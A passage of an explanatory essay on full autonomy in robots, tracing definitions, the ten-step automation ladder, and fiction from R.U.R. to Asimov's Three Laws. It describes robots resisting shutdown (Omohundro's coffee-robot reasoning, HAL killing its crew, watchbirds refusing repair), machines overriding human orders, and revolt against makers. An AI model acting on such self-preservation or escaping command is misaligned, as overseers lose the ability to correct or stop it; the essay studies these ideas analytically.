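# Full Autonomy in Robots and the Measures Proposed to Limit It, in Fiction and Theory

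## What it means for a robot to be fully autonomous

The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the Czech name for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. It first appeared in *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about a factory that makes artificial workers. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the word further back to the Slavic root *rab*, meaning "slave". Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word. In a 1933 newspaper article, which Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) prints in English, Čapek recalled telling Josef that he might call the workers *laboři* but found the name a bit literal, and Josef told him to call them *roboti*.

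Čapek's robots were artificial people of organic origin, not machines. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots*, the name soon came to mean mechanical servants, whether or not they looked human. The idea of a manufactured servant is much older. The same entry cites Aristotle, who saw the moving tripods of the god Hephaestus as forerunners of a working class that could replace slaves. Robots were defined by taking orders before they were associated with metal, and already in Čapek's play a robot named Radius announces that he wants no master.

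Writers, engineers, philosophers and lawmakers have since responded to Radius's problem by proposing laws built into the robot's own decision-making, devices that block its actions, off switches, human supervisors, licences and bans. Some of the disagreement over these measures arises because people use "autonomous" to describe both a vacuum cleaner that steers itself around furniture and a machine that no longer acts on its owner's wishes.

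### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers mostly use "autonomy" in a modest sense. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". "Intended" implies that someone has already decided what the robot is for, so its autonomy concerns only how well it manages alone. The glossary's definition of a robot also includes "a degree of autonomy", so by that definition every robot has some. Autonomy in this sense is usually called operational autonomy, which means pursuing a goal set by someone else without step-by-step human guidance.

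Philosophers use "autonomy" in a stronger sense than engineers do. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Immanuel Kant used it for the capacity to "give oneself the law". In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) finds the engineers' notion "oddly weak" by comparison. A self-driving car's purpose is to get from one place to another safely and efficiently, and an autonomous weapon's purpose is to neutralise all the enemy combatants in its area and nobody else. Either machine may cope with situations that its makers never foresaw, but neither chooses its purpose. Totschnig reserves the term "full autonomy" for an agent that decides for itself what to pursue, as a person might take up the search for knowledge or the cause of justice. He argues that a machine could in principle come to do this, but he does not argue that anyone can build such a machine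 today.

A fully autonomous agent chooses its final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake and uses to judge everything else it might do. Most goals only serve a final goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* repeats the common example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine will also try to acquire resources, but only because they help it make paperclips. A robot that can set and drop such subordinate goals but cannot replace its final one is no more autonomous, in Kant's sense, than a good chess program.

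Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, connects the two senses through control. An autonomous thing controls itself, but it need not control everything that acts on it. A footballer who uses the wind to bend a free kick controls the shot without controlling the wind. Wheeler borrows three measures of self-control from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from an outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Each is a matter of degree, so a machine can score high on one and low on another.

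Wheeler finds these measures useful but thinks they fall short of the kind of autonomy people fear in stories of machine rebellion. To have that autonomy, he argues, an agent must arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience and evidence. A robot that has taught itself to walk does well on Boden's first measure but has no more control than before over where it walks.

Totschnig draws too clean a line between the disciplines. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a standard for the AI industry, calls a system autonomous only if it can modify its "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works under such constraint is "heteronomous", Kant's term for the opposite of autonomous, and one that merely runs without human help under specified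 conditions is "automated". By these definitions, most robots that their makers advertise as autonomous are not. There is also some tension with the standard's definition of an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", since a machine that had rewritten its own goal would not clearly qualify.

### Autonomy from whom, over what and for how long

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomy in the engineers' sense as "relative and gradual". A machine is independent of a particular person's control, over some range of decisions, for some length of time, and calling it autonomous without specifying these tells a listener very little. Where the machine operates also matters. Totschnig points out that assembly-line robots work reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings, and the same arm would be unable to function in a busy street.

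Autonomy in the engineers' sense requires little. A thermostat meets ISO's definition because it senses the temperature and does its intended task for months with nobody nearby, though it lacks the moving parts that would make it a robot. But it decides only whether the heating is on or off, and the occupant of the house has set the temperature at which it switches.

A robot vacuum cleaner picks its own route, avoids the furniture and returns to its charger when the battery runs low, but its owner decides whether it cleans at all. It is even less independent of its manufacturer. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the glossary, distinguishes the task program, which describes the particular job, from the control program, which determines what the robot can do and which only the manufacturer can modify once the robot is installed. The manufacturer may therefore be able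 to change how a robot behaves even when it looks independent to its owner.

A Mars rover out of radio contact is harder to classify, because nobody can reach it for hours at a time. Even with a working link, a signal takes about three to twenty-two minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so no driver on Earth could steer the rover away from a rock in time. The rover has to choose its own path and keep itself safe, and no one can veto what it does. This gives it a great deal of operational autonomy. It is not fully autonomous, however, because it is still carrying out a plan that a team on Earth wrote, and the team can send another when the link returns.

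Suppose a robot assigned to stack crates instead spends the night sorting the warehouse's rubbish by colour. It may have a fault or have misread an instruction. It may be clearing a path to the crates, in which case sorting is a subordinate goal. Or it may have replaced the goal of stacking crates with one of its own. The robot has given itself a law only in this last case, and a watchman could not tell which explanation was right just by watching it sort. The difference would show when he ordered it back to work. A robot that still has its assigned goal has a reason to comply, while one that has replaced that goal would treat the order only as information about its surroundings.

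Lawmakers tend to use the operational sense of autonomy. The European Union's new machinery law defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work in its area of operation without an operator's permanent involvement. bidt's *autonomous systems*, an explainer from a Bavarian research institute, objects that under this wording a machine whose safety function fails would stop being autonomous, when we would naturally say it had stopped being safe. The objection is fair, and it shows how easily a legal definition of autonomy can end up defining something else, in this case safety.

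### The ten-step ladder

The best-known attempt to measure operational autonomy comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles equipped with cameras and mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer could take over. It ranked the possibilities on a ten-level scale. The table paraphrases the version in general use, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

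| Step | What the computer does | What the person still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The choice and the action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The choice and the action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The choice and the action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval or refusal |
| 6 | Acts by itself after a limited delay | A veto during the delay |
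| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Knowledge after the fact |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Knowledge on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

A person can prevent a particular action up to step 6, though they may have to act quickly. From step 7 on, the computer acts before the person hears of it, and the steps differ mainly in what the computer reports.

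The ladder has long been in use, and Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken it "more seriously than were expected". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) collects criticisms of it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, including that a single number doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves split the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, and a machine can be at a different step of the ladder for each. A bomb-disposal robot might map a room and pick out a suspicious package unaided while its operator makes every decision and guides every movement of the arm. An old washing machine does all of the washing but perceives almost nothing. Both could accurately be placed in the middle of the ladder, but the placement would be useless because it wouldn't show how they differ.

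Shneiderman objects that, on the ladder, more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate scales. A surgical robot is high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, and a bicycle is the reverse. This seems right as advice to designers, but the break at step 7 remains, and Shneiderman grants that with airbags and pacemakers there is no time for a person to intervene.

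The airbag also shows that the ladder, even at step 10, describes who makes the decisions but not who chose the goal. An airbag fires without human approval or any chance of a veto, yet nobody supposes that it has purposes of its own. The six-level scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers drew up for cars has the same gap. In Shneiderman's summary, its top level is "full autonomy", which means only that the car can drive as well as a person in every situation, while the passenger still chooses the destination.

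### Command, override and oversight

An external command, such as a shouted "stop", is an order from a person or institution that the robot ought to follow. It works only if the robot receives it, understands it and acts on it. An override, such as cutting the power, is an outside intervention that replaces or stops what the robot has chosen to do, without needing the robot's cooperation. Engineers also use "override" when a robot's program overrules a person. In the semi-autonomous mode that ISO describes, a person's steering can override the program, and the program can override the person to avoid a collision.

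Oversight is the standing ability of people to watch, correct and stop a machine. It requires an override, but people must also know that the system exists and how to override it. Shneiderman gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which crashed twice. Its designers trusted an automatic flight-control system so much that they left it out of the user manual, and the pilots were not trained to switch to manual override.

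Full autonomy means only that commands do not bind the robot. A fully autonomous robot might still obey every order because it had decided that obedience was worthwhile, and it might be small enough for a child to unplug. The silent Mars rover, by contrast, is completely bound by its orders, but nobody can enforce them. Any proposal to restrain a robot must therefore address separately what the robot is trying to do and whether people can stop it.

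### The "Frankenstein complex"

According to popular history, early science fiction was full of robots that turned on their makers until the American writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots the Three Laws of Robotics, built-in rules that put human safety first. Asimov told the same story, saying he devised the laws with the help of his editor, John W. Campbell, in response to a "Frankenstein complex", a fear of technology he named after Mary Shelley's novel about a man-made creature that turns on its creator.

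The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds little evidence of a Frankenstein complex in the robot stories that appeared around September 1940, when Asimov published his first, "Strange Playfellow". Sympathetic robots were already in fashion. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), a man marries an ideal mechanical woman. Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939), whose title Asimov's collection later shared, was a parable against the Frankenstein idea. Robots sacrifice themselves for others in F. Orlin Tremaine's "True Confession" (1940) and Ray Cummings's "Almost Human" (1941), and Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" (1940) ranks its robot above humans.

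Hostile robots had appeared in magazines of the early 1930s, before Asimov wrote about them. In Abner J. Gelula's "Automaton" (1931), a robot with designs on its creator's daughter has to be destroyed, and in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), a robot takes over the world. But the phrase "Frankenstein complex" dates only from 1947, when Asimov used it in "Little Lost Robot", his first story with a sinister robot. By then the atom bomb had made readers suspicious of technology again, and most robot stories of the following decade involved some conflict between people and machines.

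## How a robot comes to escape command

A robot can escape command without having a purpose of its own. In most of the best-known stories, the robot is still doing its assigned job when people discover that they cannot stop it. Depending on the story, command may fail because of how an order is worded, something the robot learns later, or a conflict between two orders, or it may fail only when somebody tries to switch the robot off. In other stories, the robot takes up a purpose of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational machine could ever do so.

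### A standing order taken literally

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer to do all the work. Their Prime Directive is to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They cook, build and drive better than anyone in the town, and they take away whatever might injure someone, such as kitchen knives and carpenters' tools. Because misery about this is also a harm, the humanoids treat it, going as far as permanent tranquillisers or lobotomy, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. By the end, the main character, a former robot salesman, sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

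The humanoids never rebel. Their directive tells them to obey people and to guard them, but guarding always takes priority, so they refuse an order to go away because it would leave the person unprotected. Their inventor, Sledge, cannot correct this, because he made them proof against human tampering. He therefore lost command of them when he switched them on, long before they refused anyone's order. When he tries to destroy the centre that controls them, they stop him and operate on his brain.

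In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described this problem in general terms. He rejected the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He drew his examples from folk tales about magic that follows commands literally. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell that stops it. In Wiener's industrial version, a factory is programmed to make as many bottles as possible, and its owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

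Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A badly worded order does limited damage when someone can notice the mistake and stop the machine. The bottle manufacturer can stop the machine but does not notice in time. Wiener compares this failure to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because the patient can no longer sense the body's position. Williamson's townspeople, by contrast, can see what is wrong but have no way to stop it.

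### Learning that widens the task

A machine that learns can also change how it interprets its orders after it has started work. In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), thousands of flying machines detect the brain waves and glandular changes of a person about to kill and knock that person down with an electric shock. Some killers show none of these signs, and the birds would stop only about 70 per cent of murders, so the manufacturers add learning circuits that let each bird discover new signs of murder and share them with all the others.

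The engineers define murder as violence by which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another, but they do not specify which organisms count. At first the birds work as intended, stopping a panicking thief and an unemotional hired gunman. Then they knock out a slaughterhouse worker, break up an execution and keep a starving family from fishing. A surgeon's patient dies because a bird mistakes the operation for an attack. Soon the birds are defending cars from drivers who want to turn off the engine and the Earth from farmers who want to plough it.

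The wider definition also makes the birds' measure of their own success unreliable. As they count more acts as murder, they see the number of murders rise and infer that mild shocks have failed. They then start giving lethal shocks, which their original instructions allow as a last resort.

The birds reason carefully from the engineers' definition, which covered fish and cattle from the start because they are living organisms. Macintyre, the chief engineer, says that they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen, a manufacturer who has had doubts all along, answers that they would first have to know what murder is, and that people who knew that would not need watchbirds. His second claim is a little too simple, since people can know what murder is and still commit it. But he is right that murder is hard to define. Most people can recognise a murder, but very few could write a rule that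 picks out murders and nothing else.

For much of the story, people can still regain control. The watchbirds have no central control, but they return to the factory once a week for repairs, and engineers can turn them off there one by one. After the first shutdowns, the remaining birds learn what happened and conclude that they are living organisms too. Applying their orders, they now treat turning off a watchbird as murder and stop coming back, so people lose command of them.

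The government's remedy is the Hawk, a faster, armoured machine that hunts watchbirds. Gelsen had suggested letting the watchbirds wear out, but that would have taken six months to a year, and famine was already beginning. The Hawk has learning circuits of its own but no restricting circuits or remote control, because its makers are rushing to end the emergency the watchbirds caused and think that remote control would be too slow. At the end of the story, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill.

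Wiener was already worried about learning machines in 1960. Draughts programs of the time could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, even though they could only change the weight they gave to factors that people had chosen. He thought this was enough for them to escape their makers' fully effective control, because the makers no longer understood many of the steps by which the machine reached a move. Still, a draughts program learns only how to win, and winning is defined by the rules of the game. Wiener was more alarmed by the example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win under those rules while the country is destroyed.

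### Orders that conflict

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working. The two astronauts who are awake, Bowman and Poole, discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation, and tries to keep Bowman out of the ship. Stanley Kubrick's film never explains what went wrong, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL's first mistakes come from the strain of conflicting demands. Its makers designed it to report information truthfully, and the mission's planners then told it to hide the real purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole.

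In Clarke's account, command failed before launch, when people gave HAL two orders it could not fully carry out together and no way to decide which took priority. The astronauts could not decide either, because they did not know one of the orders existed.

One remedy is to rank the orders. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Louise Dennis, 2020) describes similar systems, which prefer any action that satisfies a given logical rule to any action that breaks it, however large the reward for breaking it. If secrecy had ranked strictly above candour, HAL could have lied without difficulty, and with the opposite ranking it would have told the crew everything. The planners could have predicted either result. But a ranking helps only if its author has foreseen what the higher order will come to cover. Sheckley's birds have a built-in order to return for repairs and a stronger order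 to protect life. Once they count their own lives among those to protect, they obey the stronger order and stay in the air.

### Staying switched on

Whatever caused HAL's first mistake, it starts killing the crew because the astronauts are about to disconnect it and it believes that the mission depends on it. It would have had that reason even if nobody had asked it to keep a secret. Bowman eventually disconnects HAL while it pleads with him. Researchers later restaged this scene with volunteers and a talking robot.

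The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine that pursues a goal and can foresee the results of its actions will usually try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal from changing, unless its designers take care to prevent this. His example is a robot that only plays chess, which would resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, similarly remarks that a robot that has to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to protect itself, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

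Suppose the robot estimates that the coffee has a 95 per cent chance of arriving if the robot stays on and a 20 per cent chance if somebody switches it off, since a person might go instead. If coffee is all that it values, it will resist being switched off whenever resisting lowers the chance of coffee by less than the 75-point difference. The same reasoning applies to other tasks, which is why Omohundro and Russell expect this behaviour from machines with very different goals. The robot must, however, understand that the switch would stop it and have some way to interfere. A robot vacuum cleaner meets neither condition, so it does not resist when its owner turns it off. A robot would also have no reason to resist if it expected someone else to finish the job just as well, or if it treated a person's wish to switch it off as evidence about what that person wants. Russell and his colleagues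 have analysed this last possibility as a game between a person and a robot.

The watchbirds resist shutdown for a slightly different reason. Their task is to protect living things, and they have come to count themselves among them, so they defend themselves as they would any other living thing. The coffee robot protects itself only so that it can finish its errand, and places no value on its own existence. The difference matters little to someone trying to switch either one off. Such a robot can obey every order for years, as long as the orders are compatible with its goal, and then resist the first attempt to turn it off.

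### The revolt in *R.U.R.*

In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek's Robots, unlike all these machines, turn against the work itself. This account follows the English stage version (Čapek, 1923). The Robots are made in a factory on a remote island, where old Rossum discovered how to make living matter. Young Rossum, an engineer, simplified the design and left out whatever did not help with work, including enjoyment and most of the sense of pain. Occasionally a Robot throws down what it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", regard it as a mechanical breakdown and send the Robot to the stamping mill. Helena Glory, who came to liberate the Robots, suspects it is the beginning of a soul. She marries Harry Domin, the general manager, and stays on the island.

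Over the next ten years, workers in America smash Robots, other people give the Robots guns to use against the workers, and governments then buy Robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. Human births have stopped. Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, has secretly altered a few hundred Robots. Helena asked him to give them souls, because she thought Robots would not hate people if they were more like them. Gall could change only their bodies, and he mainly changed what he calls their "irritability".

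Radius, one of the altered Robots, smashes some statues and refuses to work. He tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Gall examines him by pricking his hand and threatening him with the stamping mill. Radius's heart flutters and his pupils react, and Gall doubts that he is still a Robot. Under a strict rule, every Robot goes to the mill after an attack, but Helena has Radius spared.

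A week earlier, the last steamer had brought news that Robots at Le Havre had formed an organisation and issued a manifesto to Robots throughout the world. No letters, telegrams or ships have reached the island since. When the mail boat appears exactly on time, the managers assume that the revolt has failed, and Domin explains how he will prevent another. Factories in every country will make "National Robots" of different colours and languages. They will not understand one another, and people will encourage them to hate Robots from other factories. The plan would keep disobedient Robots from uniting, without making any of them more obedient, by filling the world with hostile armies. Domin never gets to try it, because the boat has brought only leaflets ordering Robots to kill all human beings, spare the factories and then return to work.

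Surrounded by Robots, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses to altering some of the Robots. Busman, the business manager, calculates that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones and decides that Gall's experiment made no difference. He blames the number of Robots, which he blames on the customers. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone in the room, himself included. They hope to trade old Rossum's manuscript, without which nobody can make Robots, for their escape, but Helena burned it that morning to shut down the factory. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

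Gall may still be to blame for the revolt, despite Busman's arithmetic. The leaflet is a set of orders, and ordinary Robots had been following orders to kill for years. A few hundred Robots with purposes of their own might have been enough to start the revolt if the millions simply accepted a new commander. Čapek does not settle the matter, but the epilogue fits this reading. A year after the victory, the Robots are still mining coal and running nine million spindles day and night, though they have no room left for what they make. When Alquist asks who it is all for, Radius says they had thought it was for future generations, but they cannot produce any, and the last Robot will be dead within twenty years. The only hope comes from two Robots, Primus and another Helena, who are each willing to die for the other. Alquist sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

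Wiener wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This explains why an intelligent machine might be hard to control, but not how it could acquire a new purpose. There is a well-known argument that a rational machine never would.

### Whether a rational agent can change its final goal

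Totschnig calls this the "finality argument" and finds it in the work of Omohundro and of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two prominent writers on the risks of advanced AI. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal, since otherwise it would have no grounds for doing one thing rather than another.
2. It judges every possible action by how well the action serves the final goal it has now.
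3. Replacing that goal is itself an action, and one that makes the present goal less likely to come about.
4. No higher goal could justify the replacement, because nothing ranks above a final goal.
5. A rational agent will therefore never replace its final goal.

If the warehouse robot's final goal is to stack crates, it might expect to stack 1,000 this month if it keeps that goal and none if it switches to sorting rubbish. It has to choose by its present standard, which counts only crates, so it would keep its goal even if it could become a superb sorter and, by its new standard, be delighted with the change.

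Supporters of the argument see both danger and hope in a machine's persistence. The paperclip machine would pursue its foolish goal even if doing so destroyed the world. A machine with the goal of serving humanity would be just as persistent, so people would need to get the goal right only once.

Totschnig considers two quick objections to the view that a machine would never change its final goal, and admits that neither is decisive. The first is that people do change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up politics for family life. Supporters of the view reply that evolution left people with a jumble of competing motives and no final goal, a flaw that engineers need not copy. The second is that it seems stupid to pursue paperclips without ever reconsidering. Supporters answer that this projects human good sense onto a machine that may think differently.

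Totschnig objects that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world, in part because the agent has to interpret what the goal means. Once a paperclip maximiser has used up all the paper and all the people, it has to decide whether a bent wire is still a paperclip. A more technical definition would not settle such questions for good, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, and theories change. A machine with instructions about "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what to do on learning that phlogiston does not exist. The machine's behaviour might change beyond recognition even if the wording of its goal stayed the same. Totschnig says that for practical purposes this already amounts to full autonomy.

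The other part of Totschnig's case concerns whether the agent accepts the goal. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would therefore know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and it would drop a goal that none of its values supported. This is the weaker part of his case, though he regards it as the incontrovertible one. A machine could know that people expect reasons for a goal without caring whether its own goal has any. The crate-stacking robot could explain why stacking crates is pointless and still continue to stack them. Totschnig can show that it would stop only if it has some motive besides stacking crates, and the finality argument assumes that it has none.

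Dennis, replying to Totschnig, makes a more practical objection to the argument. Its supporters assume that the agent can foresee what its actions will do, but no agent has a perfect model of the world, since such a model would have to be as complex as the world. A robot that would never knowingly change its goal might therefore change it by accident. A machine with little time or memory may also settle for an action that is good enough, or prefer a small safe gain to a large risky one, and such a machine might sometimes change its goal on purpose. Her point about accidents is hard to dispute, but although a robot that changes its goal by mistake has escaped command, the accident is closer to a fault than to self-government.

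Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a goal that can change. A machine with the fixed aim of serving humanity might make paperclips until there were enough and then turn to something more useful, and most observers would call it fully autonomous. It would not be autonomous in the sense that Totschnig took from Kant, because somebody else chose the aim by which it judges everything. But her example shows that an observer could learn little about a machine's final goal from the variety of things it does. She adds that a machine might choose its own goals and still be friendly if people could instil lasting values in it and state those values accurately.

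Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against imagining the machine as a person, and Totschnig complains that they imagine it as one of today's computer programs. The ethicist Pär Segerdahl (2022), discussing Totschnig's article, asks whether it is meaningful at all to look for the right human self-image to project onto future AI. The finality argument holds for the idealised agent that its premises describe, but whether anyone will build such an agent is an engineering question that cannot be settled from those premises.

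### Where full autonomy is necessary

Only Radius needs full autonomy in the philosophical sense to escape command. The humanoids could confine everyone to an armchair while keeping exactly the goal that Sledge gave them. HAL needs only a mission and a threat to it, and the coffee robot needs only an errand. But if Radius had kept the goal of serving people, he would have had no reason to want to rule them and would have gone on looking after Domin's library.

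Sheckley's watchbirds are a doubtful case of full autonomy. They reinterpret their task as they learn, which Totschnig would count as full autonomy in a machine with a general understanding of the world, but they lack that understanding. They never question whether preventing murder is worthwhile, and they pursue that goal far more strictly than their makers intended.

Making a robot's final goal unchangeable would therefore prevent only a revolt like Radius's. It would also lock in a badly worded goal, as Sledge did when he made it impossible for humans to tamper with the humanoids.

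## Asimov's Three Laws as a chain of command

Like Sledge's humanoids, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories have fixed rules, which the manufacturer builds into their "positronic" brains and which no owner can remove. Asimov's robots have three, in order of rank:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
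3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's laws put obedience second, after protecting humans. A robot must refuse an order to hurt someone and ignore an order to stand by while someone drowns, so the laws limit the person giving orders as well as the robot. The robot's own survival comes last. If its owner tells it to hold still while a mechanic takes it apart, it must obey unless losing it would put somebody in danger. That exception becomes important later in the stories.

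The First Law contains two rules. A robot can obey the ban on injuring people by doing nothing, but the clause about inaction gives it a permanent duty to protect them, unasked and even against their wishes. Williamson's humanoids also rank guarding people above obeying them. Asimov traced the inaction clause to a satirical couplet by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough: "Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive / Officiously to keep alive."

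Other writers did not always put safety first or rank their rules. Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* points to a story that William P. McGivern published in June 1941, nine months before Asimov's laws appeared together in print. McGivern's robot must be industrious, efficient and useful. These rules don't protect anybody or establish which one the robot should follow when two conflict.

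Asimov and Campbell each gave the other credit for the laws. Asimov dated them to a conversation with Campbell on 23 December 1940, when he was 20. According to *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009), which summarises his autobiography, Asimov remembered Campbell ticking them off on his fingers, while Campbell said he had only summed up the logic of the robot stories Asimov had written. The two accounts are compatible, since an editor can spot a rule that a writer has been following without stating it. According to *Laws of Robotics*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the First Law appears on its own in "Liar!" (May 1941) and all three appear in "Runaround" (March 1942). Asimov dedicated *I, Robot*, the 1950 collection of these stories, to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots".

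### A robot stuck between two laws

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury with one modern robot, Speedy. The equipment that shields their station from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends Speedy to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later the robot has not come back, and Donovan has tracked it circling the pool four times in two hours.

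Powell works out why. Donovan gave the order casually, ending with "Go get it", so the Second Law has only a weak effect. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer strengthened its Third Law. Volcanic gas seeping from the ground near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron. As Speedy approaches, the danger increases until the two laws balance.

A toy model, which is not in the story, shows how this works. Let the order pull the robot towards the pool with a constant strength S. Let the danger push it away with a strength of k/r², where r is the distance from the pool and k depends on how dangerous the pool is and how strongly the robot values its survival. The two balance when S = k/r², which gives:

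r = √(k/S)

If k is 400 and S is 4, the robot stalls 10 units from the pool. At 8 units the push is 6.25, which is stronger than the pull, so the robot retreats. At 12 units the push is only about 2.8, so it advances again. The push and pull are equal at every point 10 units from the pool, so the robot is free to circle at that distance.

Making the order four times as strong, to S = 16, only moves the stall to 5 units. In this model no order gets the robot all the way to the pool, because the push grows without limit as r shrinks. That is a flaw in the model, since real danger would level off somewhere. If the push never rose above 25, an order with a strength of 26 would be enough. Powell likewise assumes that a firm order can send a robot into danger.

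By the time he understands this, Speedy is no longer taking orders. The conflict has disrupted its brain, and it answers the men with scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan. Donovan suggests increasing the danger instead, to drive the robot back towards them. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. Speedy retreats, but when the gas drifts away it returns to its circle. As Powell says, they can "only change the position of balance". In the model, raising k from 400 to 900 moves the stall from 10 units out to 15, and it moves back when k falls again.

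The First Law outweighs the other two wherever the robot is standing. Powell walks out into the sunlight until he has gone too far to get back alive, then calls for help. Neither the pool nor the gas can cancel Speedy's reason to move towards him, and it carries him to the shade. The men then send it to another pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

Another robot disobeys Powell during the rescue. He has ridden out on one of the older robots, which was designed to move only with a rider. When he is in danger, it comes toward him without one. He orders it to stay away and then to stop, but it keeps coming because the same law that brings Speedy back under command makes it ignore his orders.

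"Runaround" also shows that the laws are not quite the strict ranking that Powell recites. If the Second Law always overrode the Third, Speedy would have walked into the gas because of a casual order. Instead, the weight of each law depends on the wording of the order, the size of the risk and the robot's design. This is sensible because it helps prevent a careless order from destroying a robot worth as much as a battleship. But it also means that a person giving an order cannot tell from the laws alone whether the robot will obey.

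A single law can also conflict with itself. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot called Herbie tells people whatever they want to hear, because it counts disappointment as harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin, humiliated by one of these lies, points out that Herbie will hurt two of her colleagues whether or not it gives them the answer to a problem. She repeats this until Herbie's brain fails. No safeguard stops this method, and anyone who can think of a suitable dilemma could use it.

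Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical legend that starves between two equally attractive meals. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), he suggests that a robot should recognise such a deadlock and then either choose at random or move a little and think again. Moving a little would help the donkey by bringing it closer to one meal, but it would not help Speedy, because both laws push it back to the same distance. Speedy would have to choose at random and stick to its choice, as Asimov's more advanced robots do in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983).

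### A First Law cut short

Powell recovers Speedy by using the inaction clause. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the manufacturer has removed that clause from some of its robots, and people have great difficulty recovering one of them.

Technicians at a research base in space sometimes have to work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. Because a technician might lose track of time and stay too long, the robots rush in to drag them out, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. Ordering the robots to keep out does not work, since the First Law outranks the order. The government therefore secretly obtains a few robots whose First Law forbids them to harm a human being but does not require them to prevent harm.

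One of these robots, Nestor 10, keeps pestering a physicist who is having a bad week. He swears at it and tells it, "Go lose yourself." The robot obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary robots of the same model on a cargo ship. All 63 deny being the missing one, and nobody can countermand the order, because the person with the most authority over the robot gave it with the greatest possible urgency. Calvin wants to destroy all 63, but Bogert, the company's mathematician, objects that they cost $30,000 each.

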